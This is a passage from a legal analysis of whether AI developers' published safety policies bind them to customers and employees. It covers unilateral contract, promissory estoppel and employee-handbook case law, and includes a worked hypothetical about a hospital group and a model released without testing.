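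A business customer could make the same argument against an AI developer that showed buyers its safety policy during a sale. The argument would be weaker if the policy appeared only elsewhere on the developer's website. ABTA also told readers what it would do for them in particular, whereas a promise to hold back a dangerous model protects everyone. And an English decision doesn't bind a court in California, where the judges in *Doe v. Wal-Mart* read the word "will" much more strictly.

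### What a safety policy asks people to do

Doing an act that a promise mentions doesn't always form a contract. The American scholar Samuel Williston imagined a man who tells a tramp to go around the corner and buy a coat on the man's credit. The walk to the shop is only a condition of receiving a gift, because the man doesn't want it in exchange for the coat. A court would ask whether the AI developer wanted the reader's act in exchange for its promise, or whether the act was incidental, like the walk.

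Cases about competitive bids show what a real request looks like. *Formation of the contract*, a chapter in an English textbook, compares two of them. In *Spencer v Harding* (1870), sellers sent out a circular inviting bids for some stock and then refused the highest one. They won because they had never promised to accept it. In the *Harvela* litigation of the 1980s, the sellers had asked two rivals for sealed bids and written "we bind ourselves to accept" the highest, so they had to accept it. In a 1990 case, Blackpool's council invited seven parties to bid for the right to run pleasure flights. Nobody emptied the letter box, so the council overlooked a bid that had arrived on time. The council hadn't written anything like "we bind ourselves", but the court still found a promise to consider every bid that followed the council's rules.

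Developers want people to buy their products, and a customer's fee would be good consideration. The fee already pays for access to the model under the terms of service, but one payment can support several promises. The customer would still have to show that the developer presented the safety policy as part of the deal, and the signed terms may rule that out.

Free use could also be consideration, since it brings a developer data and market share, much as use of the smoke ball brought sales. But a developer's safety policy contains no instructions like the smoke ball company's, which told people exactly what to do and how often.

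Taking a job with the developer is a more plausible way to accept the offer, because a developer may use its reputation for safety to recruit, and many courts already treat employee handbooks as offers that staff accept by working. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, fit the unilateral contract model best because the developer names both the act and the reward.

### Two ways to write the same policy

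Suppose a developer publishes this sentence: "If you deploy our model, we will notify you of any failed evaluation." A hospital group reads it, uses the model to build a tool for sorting emergency patients, and pays for every use. The developer then finds that the model fails an evaluation for dangerous medical advice and does not notify the hospital group.

The hospital group has a good claim. The sentence is addressed to "you", and deployment earns the developer money, so it looks like something the developer was asking for. "Failed" can be judged against the developer's own pass mark. The hospital group didn't need to announce its acceptance, since the developer could see the account being used. That would be different if the developer had released the model's weights for anyone to download, because section 54 of the Restatement generally requires people who know that the promisor is unlikely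 to learn of their performance to make a reasonable effort to notify the promisor.

Now suppose the developer had written, "We investigate every failed evaluation." The hospital group may find that just as reassuring, but the developer has not offered it anything or asked it to do anything. At most, the hospital group has a claim for deception if the developer never investigated.

A harder version is "We notify companies that deploy our models of failed evaluations." It describes a practice, and Hirst would probably have read it as nothing more. But according to the case note *Bowerman and Another v Association of British Travel Agents Ltd*, the phrase "ABTA arranges re-imbursement", also in the present tense, counted as an offer in the travel agents' case. On the majority's approach, the developer might be bound because it tells a particular group of customers what it does for them.

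Most sentences in real safety policies resemble the one about investigations. They concern the developer's own tests, committees and release decisions. They don't specify an act by which a reader could accept, so a reader who wants to accept has to supply one.

### How courts revived the unilateral contract

In the late 1930s the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued that unilateral contracts were so rare that they belonged in a "freak tent". He complained that law teachers had to illustrate them with stories about climbing greased flagpoles. The second Restatement's drafters largely agreed and dropped the term.

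Pettit (2019), in *Modern Unilateral Contracts*, a reprint of an article from the early 1980s, argues that the courts had meanwhile gone the other way. Pettit counted more than fifty retirement-benefit cases since 1964 in which courts had used unilateral contract, openly or implicitly, and more than twenty bonus cases. Judges had also applied it to universities, prosecutors and state agencies. The typical claimant was an individual facing a large organization. An employee can usually quit and a student can drop out, so neither has promised anything, and unilateral contract allowed judges to bind the organization alone. In Llewellyn's time mostly defendants used the theory, to argue that they had withdrawn an offer before anyone accepted it, but by the 1980s it was mainly used by claimants.

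Many judges inferred a promise to continue a benefit plan from a personnel manual that described the plan but didn't mention the future. In a few cases they did so despite a disclaimer. These cases are the best American support for treating a descriptive safety policy as an offer. But the employees were claiming pensions, bonuses and severance pay, which courts saw as part of their wages. It would be hard to describe a developer's promise to test its models as part of anyone's pay.

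Pettit was also uneasy about some of the results. In a 1976 case, a viewing stand collapsed at a high school football game in Alabama. The school board was immune from an ordinary injury claim, so the state's highest court found an implied promise of safe premises in the sale of the tickets. Pettit considered such implied promises a fiction that let judges impose a duty without explaining why. Someone injured by an AI system might also claim an implied promise of safety, and a skeptical judge could object, as Pettit did, that the promise is a fiction.

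California judges have sometimes been more cautious. In *Blatt v. University of Southern California* (1970), a law graduate sued to get into an honor society, alleging that he had been told the top ten percent of the class were eligible. The society had turned him down because he hadn't worked on the law review. The court deferred to the academics' choice because his allegations didn't show that it was arbitrary or discriminatory. It also rejected his unilateral contract argument. An AI developer could ask for similar deference to its safety committee, though a company selling a product has a weaker case for it than a university awarding an honor.

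### People who never read the policy

Bowen wrote that the smoke ball company had contracted with people who acted "on the faith of the advertisement". Similarly, under the traditional American rule, someone who returns a lost dog without having heard of the reward can't claim it. Section 51 of the second Restatement relaxes this a little by letting people who learn of an offer partway through performance accept by finishing. If the hospital group had started building its tool in January, read the developer's promise in March and deployed in May, it would still have accepted in time.

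Employees have sometimes done better. In *Dangott v. ASG Industries* (1976), a man sued for severance pay under a company policy he hadn't known about until shortly before he lost his job. Oklahoma's highest court found for him, reasoning that publishing the policy amounted to notice to all the employees it covered. Pettit defends the result by arguing that the employer had made its promise to the workforce as a group. It would be unfair and hard to administer if two people who did the same job got different severance because only one had read the manual.

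Customers can't expect the same treatment, because the Oklahoma court remarked that the employer's argument might have impressed it in a case about sales or warranties. A chatbot user who first hears of a safety policy from a lawyer after something has gone wrong has therefore almost certainly not accepted it, and the same is true of nearly all of the public.

### Withdrawing a public offer

The promisor can normally withdraw an offer before someone accepts it. This rule used to produce an absurd result for unilateral contracts. If a man offered $100 to anyone who walked across the Brooklyn Bridge, and acceptance meant reaching the other side, he could withdraw the offer when the walker was nearly there.

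Under Section 45 of the Restatement, if an offer can be accepted only by performance, the promisor can't withdraw it once the other person has begun or offered to begin. The promisor still owes nothing unless that person finishes. Preparation doesn't count, so someone promised money for walking across a bridge is protected after stepping onto it, but not after buying shoes for the trip. For a company that adopts an AI model, the line between preparation and performance could be hard to draw. Training staff is probably preparation, and running the model for the first patients is probably performance.

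Under Section 46, a promisor can withdraw an offer to the public by giving the withdrawal as much publicity as the offer had, provided that no better way of telling people is reasonably available. The withdrawal then applies even to people who didn't see it. In April 1865 the US government advertised a $25,000 reward for the capture of John Surratt, a suspect in the plot to kill President Lincoln, and that November it published a notice canceling the reward. The following year a man named Ste. Marie, who hadn't seen the notice, told American officials where Surratt was. In *Shuey v. United States* (1875), the Supreme Court held that the government had validly withdrawn its offer.

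An AI developer that posts a new safety policy in place of the old one has probably done enough to withdraw any offer in the old one, at least for strangers. Business customers could argue that posting was not enough for them, because the developer had their email addresses and could have told them directly.

A developer cannot withdraw an offer from someone who has already accepted it. Suppose the hospital group deployed the model in May, in June the developer deleted its promise to notify customers, and in July the model failed a test. The developer's best reply is that it had always said the policy could change, as all twelve developers in METR's survey do. On that reading, it promised to notify customers only while the policy required it.

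The hospital group might cite *Sylvestre v. State* (1973), one of Pettit's main examples. Minnesota had promised its judges a pension if they served at least fifteen years and reached retirement age, and later reduced it. The state's highest court held that Minnesota was bound from the day the judges took office, although two of the claimants reached retirement age only after the change. The state was bound even though everyone knows that a legislature can amend a statute.

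Pettit found that some other judges have been more flexible, reading an implied promise as a promise to carry on unless there is a good reason to change. Under that reading, a developer could replace an outdated test, but it could not stop notifying customers just because it expected a bad result.

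## Promissory estoppel, element by element

A safety policy rarely contains a request for its readers to do anything, which is the main reason it makes a poor offer, but promissory estoppel doesn't require a request. Under section 90 of the Restatement, the claimant has to prove a promise, foreseeable and reasonable reliance, and a loss, and then persuade the court that "injustice can be avoided only by enforcement of the promise".

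### The 1932 rule and the 1981 rule

Older courts often refused to help people who had relied on a promise. In 1840 an Alabama man wrote to his brother's widow, who lived about sixty miles away, offering her a place to raise her family if she came. She gave up her home and moved with her children. Two years later he put her in an uncomfortable house in the woods, and then made her leave that too. A jury awarded her $200. In *Kirksey v. Kirksey*, which H2O's *Promissory estoppel* reprints, Alabama's highest court reversed the award because the man had only promised a gift. The judge who wrote the opinion disagreed, but his colleagues outvoted him.

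Courts made exceptions, for example by enforcing a pledge to a church once the congregation had started building. Samuel Williston named the principle behind these cases "promissory estoppel" in 1920, and the first Restatement made it a general rule in 1932. *Promissory Estoppel and Third Parties* (Metzger and Phillips, 1988) reports that the new section came with four illustrations and no commentary, and quotes the legal historian Grant Gilmore's conclusion that no one had any idea what it meant.

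The second Restatement, published in 1981, made three changes:

| | 1932 version | 1981 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who may rely | The promisee | The promisee or a third person |
| How much reliance | Action or forbearance "of a definite and substantial character" | Any action or forbearance, though its extent still matters to whether there is an injustice |
| Remedy | No mention of a limit | The court may limit it "as justice requires" |

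The drafters saw the second and third changes as linked. They apparently understood the 1932 rule to give a successful claimant everything the promisor had promised, which only substantial reliance could justify. Once courts could award part of what was promised, they could also grant relief to claimants whose reliance was less substantial. California's Supreme Court still quoted the 1932 wording in 1978, but it has since adopted the 1981 text.

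The addition of third persons could matter for AI because many customers get a model through a cloud provider or a software company and never deal with the developer. In a 1976 Pennsylvania case that Metzger and Phillips describe, Rapistan contracted to build a conveyor system for a state warehouse. Holt, another contractor, relied on Rapistan's specifications when bidding to run the warehouse, and lost money when the system fell short. Holt could not sue as a third-party beneficiary, because nothing indicated that Rapistan or the state had meant to give it any rights. Under section 90, Holt would have had to show that Rapistan should have expected a future operator to rely on its promises. Metzger and Phillips warn that this kind of liability could become very broad and needs limits.

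### A clear promise

California courts require a promise that is "clear and unambiguous in its terms". In a 2024 case reported by The Volokh Conspiracy (2024), a legal blog, Smith sued the newsletter platform Substack because its customer-service chatbot had told him that the company would respond to complaints and emails. The chatbot hadn't specified how or when. The court couldn't tell when Substack would be in breach, and noted that in theory the company had not yet breached the promise. A developer's statement that it "will address" the risks of a new model has the same weakness.

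A promise can support promissory estoppel even if it is less complete than a contractual offer. In *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores* (1965), a supermarket chain assured a baker that he could have a franchise. The baker sold his bakery and a small grocery store and moved to another town, but the parties never agreed on essential terms and the deal collapsed. Wisconsin's highest court allowed his claim because the promise did not have to be detailed enough to become a contract once accepted.

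A promisor's conduct can also fill in a vague promise. In *Harvey v. Dow* (2008), parents in Maine had spoken for years of leaving land to their children, and their daughter built a house on it for about $200,000. The father agreed to the site, obtained the building permit and did much of the construction, but the parents then refused to give her a deed. The trial judge found their promises too indefinite to enforce. Maine's highest court set that decision aside because the judge had not considered the parents' conduct along with their statements.

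The evidence for this element is mostly the version of the policy the claimant read, so a dated copy is valuable. A claimant would also want the developer's emails and sales presentations, which may contain firmer commitments than the policy. If a salesperson told a buyer "we never skip the outside test", that statement could help the buyer's claim as the father's work on the house helped his daughter's. Claims usually fail on this element because the sentence relied on is too vague or leaves the decision to the developer.

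### Reliance the developer should have expected

A promisor is responsible only for reliance that it foresaw or should have foreseen. In *Drennan v. Star Paving* (1958), a subcontractor gave a general contractor a price for paving work. The general contractor used that price in its own bid for the whole project and won. The subcontractor then withdrew. The California Supreme Court held the subcontractor to its price because it had reason to expect that the general contractor would use that price if it was the lowest.

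A developer that sends its safety policy to a hospital's purchasing department should expect the hospital to choose a supplier partly because of the promises in the policy. It has much less reason to expect a stranger to redesign a product around a sentence in an appendix. To prove that the developer should have expected reliance, a claimant would look for evidence of whom the developer wrote the policy for and how its sales staff used it. If the developer only published the policy on its website, for no particular audience, the claimant has much less evidence.

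### Proving that the promise made a difference

The claimant must also have acted because of the promise. In a California case, a steel subcontractor bid $139,511 for a job, about 40 percent below the next lowest bid. The general contractor's estimator was suspicious and telephoned to have the figures rechecked, and the subcontractor confirmed them. The subcontractor later refused to do the work, and the general contractor paid $242,171 to have it done. The two sides disagreed about what was said on the call, and both the judge and an advisory jury believed the general contractor. Richardson (1978), in *C & K Engineering Contractors v. Amber Steel Co*, upheld an award of $102,620, almost exactly the difference between the two prices.

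That telephone call is good evidence of reliance. A buyer could create similar evidence by emailing the developer to ask whether a promise in its safety policy covers the model on offer, and keeping the answer with the minutes of the meeting where it chose the supplier. Testimony years later that the policy was "important to us" is much weaker, especially if the buyer gave most of the points to price on its own scoring sheet.

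Reliance must also leave the claimant worse off. Justia, a legal website, summarizes a 2015 case in which homeowners sued Wells Fargo after it sold their house. They said they had relied on a bank employee's remark that there was no longer a date for the sale. The court found that the bank had made no promise, and that relying on the remark had not harmed the owners because they had no equity in the house.

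In California, the claimant must also prove that the broken promise caused the loss. *US Ecology, Inc. v. State* (Nares, 2005) held that the breach must be a "substantial factor" in the loss, as in an ordinary contract case. The state chose US Ecology in 1985 to build a facility for low-level radioactive waste, and later promised its "best efforts" to obtain a site at Ward Valley from the federal government. After a new governor took office in 1999, the state stopped trying to get the site. US Ecology, which put its costs and lost profits at more than $162 million, proved at trial that it had reasonably relied on the promise and that the state had broken it. It lost because the federal government had opposed the transfer for years and would probably have refused whatever the state did.

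An Indiana court had taken the opposite view in 1989. An airline had promised to find a passenger a seat on another carrier after he missed his connection, and then did nothing. The court let him recover without having to prove that the airline could have found a cheap seat. Nares treated that decision as a response to its particular facts, and the decision doesn't bind California courts.

The causation rule would be a serious obstacle for someone harmed by an AI model that the developer had promised to test. Even if the person had read the policy and relied on it, the developer could argue that the test would not have found the flaw. The developer would probably also have most of the evidence on that point.

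### Relying on a policy that can change

A reader who knows that a developer can amend its policy can hardly expect a particular sentence to stay in it forever. In *Barker v. County of Lyon*, a Minnesota court considered a county's promise, in its policy manual, to contribute to employees' health care costs after retirement. The manual had stated since 1991 that the county board could change its policies after giving employees notice and hearing their views. The court held that no employee could reasonably rely on a benefit that the county could eliminate at any time.

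A developer would cite that case early in its defense. Justia describes a similar problem in *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), where a suspended user sued Twitter for breach of contract and promissory estoppel. A federal immunity law blocked the suit, but the California court also found no valid claim under state law, noting that Twitter had expressly reserved rights over users' content.

However, expecting a developer to follow its policy while the policy is in force is more reasonable than expecting it never to change the policy. A similar distinction mattered in two California cases from 1974, in which public bodies had invited bids but kept the right to reject all of them. In *Universal By-Products v. City of Modesto*, the city rejected every bid, and a bidder recovered nothing because it had known of that risk. In *Swinerton & Walberg*, the public body accepted a bid but broke its promise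 to choose the lowest responsible bidder. The court allowed that bidder's claim, reasoning that the promise would otherwise be illusory.

A developer that publicly deletes its promise of outside testing before releasing an untested model resembles the city of Modesto. If it instead releases the model while the promise is still on its website, never having used its right to change the policy, it resembles the public body in *Swinerton*.

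The Restatement's commentary offers claimants some help even when the promisor could have withdrawn. In one illustration, a distributor wrongly tells a radio dealer that a manufacturer has approved the dealer's franchise. The dealer spends $1,150 on preparations but gets no franchise. The dealer recovers the $1,150, even though the manufacturer could have revoked the franchise at will.

Metzger and Phillips (1990), in *Promissory Estoppel and Reliance on Illusory Promises*, argue that courts should sometimes protect people who relied on a promise that committed the promisor to nothing. They acknowledge that the Restatement does not support this and that few courts have openly done it, but they believe many have reached similar results by other means, such as the duty of good faith.

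The claimant's timescale also affects whether its reliance is reasonable. A buyer that spends three months installing a model can reasonably expect the developer to follow its current policy during that time, or at least to announce a change. The same expectation is probably unreasonable for a buyer that plans ten years of spending around one sentence of the policy.

### Injustice, and a promise to a newspaper source

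The claimant must also show that only enforcing the promise can avoid an injustice. The Restatement's commentary lists several factors, including how reasonable the reliance was, how large it was compared with the remedy, and how formally the promisor made the promise. In California, a judge weighs these factors. Richardson held, over two dissents, that a claimant who relies entirely on promissory estoppel has no right to a jury, even when asking for money. A claimant who also sues for breach of contract has that right.

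Dan Cohen won such a case in Minnesota after his contract claim had failed. In October 1982, near the end of an election campaign, Cohen gave reporters from two newspapers court records showing that Marlene Johnson, a candidate for lieutenant governor, had been charged with unlawful assembly in 1969 and convicted of shoplifting in 1970. The reporters promised to keep his name secret. Their editors overruled them, partly because they thought voters should know the information came from the rival campaign, and both newspapers named him. His employer fired him the same day.

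A jury awarded Cohen $200,000 in compensation, and another $250,000 in punitive damages against each newspaper for misrepresentation. An appeals court threw out the misrepresentation claim and the punitive damages. The Minnesota Supreme Court then rejected the contract claim because reporters and sources don't think of their arrangement as a legally binding contract. It considered promissory estoppel, but thought the First Amendment ruled it out. In 1991 the US Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back.

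Simonett (1992), in *Cohen v. Cowles Media Co*, upheld the $200,000 award on promissory estoppel. The promise was unambiguous, Cohen had handed over the records because of it, and he had lost his job when the newspapers broke it. The remaining element was injustice, which Simonett found easier to recognize than justice when neither side held the moral high ground. Simonett gave the most weight to the newspapers' own view of such promises. The reporters testified that the newspapers should have kept their word. The editors who overruled them admitted that they had never broken a promise of confidentiality before or since, and a former managing editor said the newspapers had "hung Mr. Cohen out to dry".

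The case is encouraging for anyone suing over a safety policy, because the court enforced a professional commitment that nobody regarded as a contract. Testimony from a developer's safety staff that everyone at the company treated the policy as binding could be similarly powerful. But the reporters had made a specific promise to one man, who had asked for it and gave them the records in return, whereas a safety policy is addressed to the public at large and usually leaves room for judgment.

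The claimant's own behavior may also count against it. In the radioactive waste case, US Ecology's lawyers had pressed the state to reject federal proposals for more testing of the site and had warned scientists that they might face claims for damages if they took part. The trial judge held that this conduct also barred the company's claim. Nares did not need to decide whether that was right.

### How much money a court might award

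Under section 90, a court can award expectation damages, as it would for breach of contract, or only what the claimant lost by relying on the promise. The dealer in the Restatement's illustration recovers the $1,150 spent in reliance but not the lost profit on the radios. In a second version, the distributor gives the false information deliberately, with the manufacturer's approval, and requires the dealer to buy a deceased former dealer's assets to satisfy the manufacturer's moral obligation to the widow. In that version, the dealer also recovers the lost profit.

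California decisions differ on how much a plaintiff can recover. In *Kajima/Ray Wilson v. Los Angeles County Metropolitan Transportation Authority* (Brown 2000), the authority wrongly denied a subway station contract to the construction company that had submitted the lowest bid. The California Supreme Court allowed the company to recover the $44,869 it had spent on its bid, but not the $350,000 in lost profits that the trial judge had awarded. The court reasoned that the authority could have rejected every bid, and that awarding lost profits would make taxpayers pay twice for the same mistake.

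The concern about taxpayers doesn't apply to a private AI developer. In *Signal Hill Aviation v. Stroppe* (1979), a dispute between private parties, a company moved onto an airport property and repaired it because a director had promised to transfer the lease. He kept the lease and sublet the property at a much higher rent. A California court awarded the company his profits.

### A hospital group and an untested release

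Suppose a hospital group wants an AI model to draft discharge letters. It compares two developers and chooses the one whose safety policy states, "Outside experts will test every version before we release it." The group spends $300,000 connecting the model to its records system and expects to save $1 million in staff time after paying the developer's fees. Just before launch, the developer replaces the tested version with one that no outside expert has tested. The group doesn't allow untested software in patient care, so it withdraws before it has saved anything.

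| Element | The hospital group's evidence | The developer's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Clear promise | "Will test every version" allows no exceptions | This was a minor update, not a new version |
| Foreseeable reliance | The sales team sent the policy with its quote | The policy was general information for the public |
| Actual reliance | Minutes show that outside testing decided the choice | The model was also the cheapest |
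| Reasonable reliance | The promise was still in the policy on the day of the release | The policy warned that it could change |
| Loss caused by the breach | A written rule against untested software | The hospital group could have waited a few weeks for a test |
| Injustice | It wasted $300,000 on the strength of the promise | The developer offered to refund its fees |

On these facts the hospital group has a fairly good claim, as long as its contract with the developer doesn't exclude the policy. The claim would be much weaker if the minutes didn't mention testing, or if the developer had deleted the promise a month before the release and told its customers.

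Reliance damages would return the hospital group to the financial position it was in before it relied on the promise, so it would recover $300,000, or $250,000 if it could reuse $50,000 worth of the work with another model.

Expectation damages would put the hospital group where it would have been if everything had gone well. It would have saved $1 million and spent $300,000, leaving it $700,000 better off. It is now $300,000 worse off, so its claim is for $1 million. It can't also claim the $300,000, because it would have had to spend that to get the savings. If a replacement model saves it $600,000 after all costs, the claim falls to $400,000.

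The hospital group might also have lost money on the project even with a tested model. If the model would have saved only $200,000, the loss would have been $100,000. Awarding the full $300,000 would then leave the group better off than if the developer had kept its promise, which the Restatement's commentary generally rules out, so the award should be $200,000.

A court would probably award the $300,000, less anything reusable, and refuse the lost savings, because the developer promised only not to release untested versions and did not guarantee the hospital group a working model. Even if the developer had kept its promise, the outside experts might have found a serious problem, and the developer might have held the new version back for months while the hospital group saved nothing. The hospital group would have a better case for the savings if it could show that the developer already planned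 to skip the test at the time of the sale.

The hospital group might prefer an order making the developer withdraw the new version until outsiders have tested it. Under section 90, courts sometimes order people to keep their promises. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a landowner promises not to block a neighbor's view, and a court would enforce that promise directly for as long as the neighbor uses the view. But that order affects one plot of land, and compliance is easy to check. Withdrawing an AI model could disrupt thousands of other customers to help one that has already left and can be compensated with money. A judge would also have to decide what counts as an adequate test and who is independent enough to run it.

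An injunction may also come too late. Brown noted that an injunction is the most effective way to enforce the rules on public bidding, but that the work is often finished before a bidder can prove its case. Similarly, a developer may have replaced the disputed model by then. The hospital group would do better to ask before the release, but it would have to learn by then that the developer meant to skip the test. It could also ask for a narrower order keeping the old, tested version available, but the developer promised to test its models, not to keep offering them.

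## Employees: what the handbook cases do and do not support

The hospital group needed minutes, a sales quote and a written rule about software to show that a developer's promise had affected its decisions. An employee who sues over a company policy may need much less evidence. American courts have gone further in enforcing staff handbooks than in enforcing any other policies that an organization wrote by itself, without negotiation. Some courts have enforced handbooks that the employee hadn't seen when taking the job.

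Most American employment is at will, meaning either side may end it at any time without giving a reason. The handbook cases are mainly about whether an employer gave up part of that freedom by writing down how it would treat its staff.

### Three manuals that bound the employer

Charles Toussaint asked about job security when Blue Cross hired him as a manager in Michigan in 1967. He testified that the company told him he would stay as long as he did his job, and gave him a manual. Blue Cross wrote in the manual that its policy was to release employees "for just cause only", after warnings, notice and a hearing. In 1972 his supervisor told him to resign, and he didn't get all of those procedures. A jury awarded him about $73,000.

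In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Toussaint v Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Michigan* (1980), four of the seven justices voted to reinstate that award. Justice Levin, writing for them, thought the jury could have found an express agreement in what the company told Toussaint. More radically, he also reasoned that contractual rights can come from an employee's "legitimate expectations grounded in an employer's policy statements". On that theory, the rights can arise even if the parties never negotiated the policy, the employee doesn't know its details, and the employer may change it. Blue Cross presumably got a more cooperative and loyal workforce by announcing fair rules, so it couldn't ignore them when they became inconvenient.

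Justice Ryan objected that the manual did not mention Toussaint or his job, that nobody had signed it, and that Blue Cross regularly added and removed pages without telling anyone. He saw no evidence that Toussaint had taken the job, or stayed in it, because of the manual. In his view, a company shouldn't end up with a contract through "inadvertence and inattention". The objection is reasonable, but an AI developer would find it hard to claim inadvertence about a safety policy that its board approved.

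Richard Mettille started work as a loan officer at a small Minnesota bank in April 1978, under an oral agreement. The bank didn't hand out its handbook until late that year. In September 1979 the bank found serious errors in 58 loan files, 57 of which were Mettille's responsibility, and the president fired him on the day he came back from sick leave. In such cases, the handbook called for an oral reprimand, then a written one, then a meeting and possible suspension, with discharge only if the employee still did not improve. The bank took none of these earlier steps before firing him.

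The Minnesota Supreme Court's *Pine River State Bank v. Mettille* (1983) is the most useful of these cases for reading a safety policy, because Justice Simonett went through the handbook section by section. Under "Job Security", the bank had written that employment in banking was "very stable", which Simonett treated as a general statement and not an offer. Under "Disciplinary Policy", it had written that if an employee violated a company policy, "the following procedure will apply", which was definite enough to be an offer. Mettille accepted that offer by staying at work when he was free to leave, and his continued work was also the consideration. The bank's president testified that he had never meant the handbook to be part of anyone's contract, but the court went by what the bank had communicated to its staff. The jury had put Mettille's loss at $27,675.

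A judge who read a safety policy this way would disregard the developer's statements about its values and look for if-then procedures, which most of the policies contain.

Richard Woolley joined the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche in New Jersey as an engineer in 1969 and read its personnel manual about a month later. The company's written policy was to keep employees who worked "efficiently and effectively", as far as its needs allowed. The manual listed five kinds of termination, none of them dismissal for no reason, and contained instructions for managers on how to help struggling employees. The company fired Woolley in 1978 because a senior manager had lost confidence in him.

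In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche, Inc* (1985), the company argued that its manual only expressed its "philosophy". Chief Justice Wilentz of the New Jersey Supreme Court replied that every employee knows that bosses who cite "company policy" are serious. The company had almost always followed the manual, even though it believed it had no legal duty to. AI developers may well see their safety policies the same way.

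Wilentz agreed that employees accept a manual's terms by continuing to work, and cited Pettit's article on unilateral contracts to show how common this reasoning had become. But he presumed reliance and consideration, so Woolley didn't have to prove that the manual had influenced his decision to stay. If the job security terms were binding, the company could not defend itself by proving that it had a good reason to fire him, because it had skipped the procedures that might have saved his job, and Woolley had since died and couldn't respond.

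In that last ruling, Wilentz refused to let an employer argue that following the procedures it had skipped would have made no difference. A developer would want to make the same argument about a skipped test. In the radioactive waste case, by contrast, US Ecology had to prove causation.

According to the Michigan Bar Journal's *Toussaint v Blue Cross* (2009), Michigan was the first state to hold that certain company policies automatically give employees a right not to be fired without good cause. The Michigan Supreme Court (1991) later described its decision as part of a "nationwide experiment", which suggests that the law was not yet settled.

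### Bechtel's layoffs and Bechtel's business decisions

California's leading case is about John Guz, who worked for the engineering company Bechtel for 22 years. Bechtel closed his six-person unit to save money, gave its work to another office, and let him go in 1993. Bechtel had written in its termination policy that employees had "no employment agreements guaranteeing continuous service". But it had also written that it would rank employees objectively when choosing whom to lay off, and would help those it laid off find other jobs in the company.

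In *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc.* (2000), Justice Baxter of the California Supreme Court held that Bechtel's disclaimer counted as evidence but didn't settle the matter. He reasoned that an employer should not be able to use a disclaimer to escape promises it made in its own interest and meant its staff to rely on. When a company distributes formal personnel policies, a court may strongly infer that it intended them as terms of employment. Baxter therefore found enough evidence for a trial on whether Bechtel's written policies limited how it could dismiss people, and left a lower court to decide whether Guz had a case that Bechtel had broken its layoff rules.

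Guz also wanted a broader right to keep his job unless Bechtel had good cause to end it. Baxter refused to infer such a right from long service, raises and good reviews. The duty of good faith that the law implies in every contract didn't give Guz that right either, because it protects the terms the parties agreed on and doesn't add new ones. Bechtel had an "absolute right" to close the unit. It may have promised its staff something about how it would choose people for layoffs, but not about how it would organize its business.

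An AI developer would say that releasing a model is a business decision, like closing a unit. Its staff would fairly answer that the developer wrote a policy about releases, while Bechtel never wrote one about when it would close units. The staff would still have to show that the developer made the promise to them as employees.

Under section 2.05 of the American Law Institute's Restatement of Employment Law, published in 2015, a policy statement that an employer makes available to its staff binds the employer if, reasonably read in context, it limits the employer's power to end their employment. The section requires no signature or negotiation, but it covers only limits on dismissal. An employee who wants to enforce any other kind of policy has to rely on the ordinary rules about contracts and reliance.

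Michigan's judges also refused to extend their legitimate-expectations theory from dismissal to pay in *Dumas v. Auto Club Insurance Association* (1991), according to a summary by Midpage, a legal research service. If the theory doesn't cover an employee's pay, it is unlikely to cover the release of an AI model.

### Disclaimers and signed letters

To protect themselves, employers soon began using the disclaimer Wilentz had practically drafted, a prominent statement that the company promises nothing in the manual and may fire anyone with or without cause. New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions still require a disclaimer to be straightforward and free of confusing language.

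A general disclaimer in a handbook does not always defeat a contract claim. In *Hall v. City of Plainview* (2021), a city refused to pay a departing employee for accrued time off, and the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the handbook's general disclaimer did not clearly rule out a contract to pay it. According to the law firm Taft's *When is Your Employee Handbook a Contract?*, the time off amounted to roughly 45 weeks of vacation, the vote was five to two, and the majority called its decision "fact specific".

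In California, a signed at-will agreement protects the employer better than a handbook disclaimer. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a law firm's guide for employers, cites *Guz* for the point that an implied understanding cannot override an at-will agreement the employee has signed. The agreement can be very short. Proskauer's *Dore v. Arnold Worldwide, Inc.* (2006) describes a case in which a manager had countersigned a letter that allowed either side to end his employment "at any time". The letter didn't specify whether the employer needed a reason, but the California Supreme Court found it clear enough to defeat his claim.

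An AI researcher who has countersigned a letter like that can't plausibly argue that a safety policy gave them general job security. They could still argue that the company made a narrower promise, such as not to punish people for reporting problems.

### Changing the policy: *Asmus* and *Demasse*

An employer that omitted a disclaimer may still be able to change the policy, but state courts disagree about what the employer must do first.

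In 1986 Pacific Bell promised its managers that if it eliminated their jobs, it would retrain them and move them to other management positions. It said it would keep this policy "so long as there is no change that will materially affect" its business plan. It assured the managers that this condition was not meant as an "easy out" and that it referred to a serious financial situation. In January 1990 the chief executive warned them that the policy might not survive. In October 1991 the company announced that the policy would end the following April, and offered better pensions to those who stayed and severance packages to those who left. Sixty managers eventually sued, although 52 of them had signed away their claims. Pacific Bell argued that it could end the policy whether or not the condition had occurred, and chose not to argue that it had.

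In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court held by four votes to three that an employer may end an indefinite policy if it has kept the policy for a reasonable time, gives reasonable notice and leaves vested benefits alone. Justice Chin, writing for the majority, considered the policy's phrase about the business plan too vague to fix how long the policy had to last. Pacific Bell's managers accepted the new terms by continuing to work. They argued that a promise the company could end in this way was illusory, but Chin replied that Pacific Bell had been bound to follow the policy while it was in force. The Ninth Circuit, in the federal case of the same name, then held that the company had been entitled to end the policy.

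Chief Justice George dissented, pointing out that Pacific Bell had repeatedly conceded that the condition had not occurred. Under the ruling, a company could promise workers job security when they were scarce and withdraw it in a downturn, when they would need it. He wrote that, in the majority's view, "not even a promise to maintain the promise" was a real one. AI developers' promises to pause raise a similar worry, because they are easy to keep until a rival is close behind, which is also when a developer most wants to amend them.

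A year earlier, an Arizona court had reached the opposite result. ITT's handbooks for hourly workers at a defense contractor near Phoenix had long provided that the company would lay off its newest workers first. In 1989 ITT added a clause that let it change the handbook, and the workers signed a form acknowledging that they had received the new edition. In 1993 it changed the basis for layoffs from seniority to ability and performance. Ten days after the change took effect, it began laying off longer-serving workers ahead of newer ones.

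In the Arizona Supreme Court's *Demasse v. ITT Corporation*, Justice Feldman assumed that the seniority rule had become part of the workers' contracts. ITT could then change it only as it could any other contract term, with an offer, acceptance and new consideration. Continuing to work was neither acceptance nor consideration. If it were, workers could keep their rights only by quitting, and an employer could get released from a promise by threatening to break it. The signed forms didn't help ITT, because it had not told the workers that they were giving anything up.

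| | California (*Asmus*) | Arizona (*Demasse*) |
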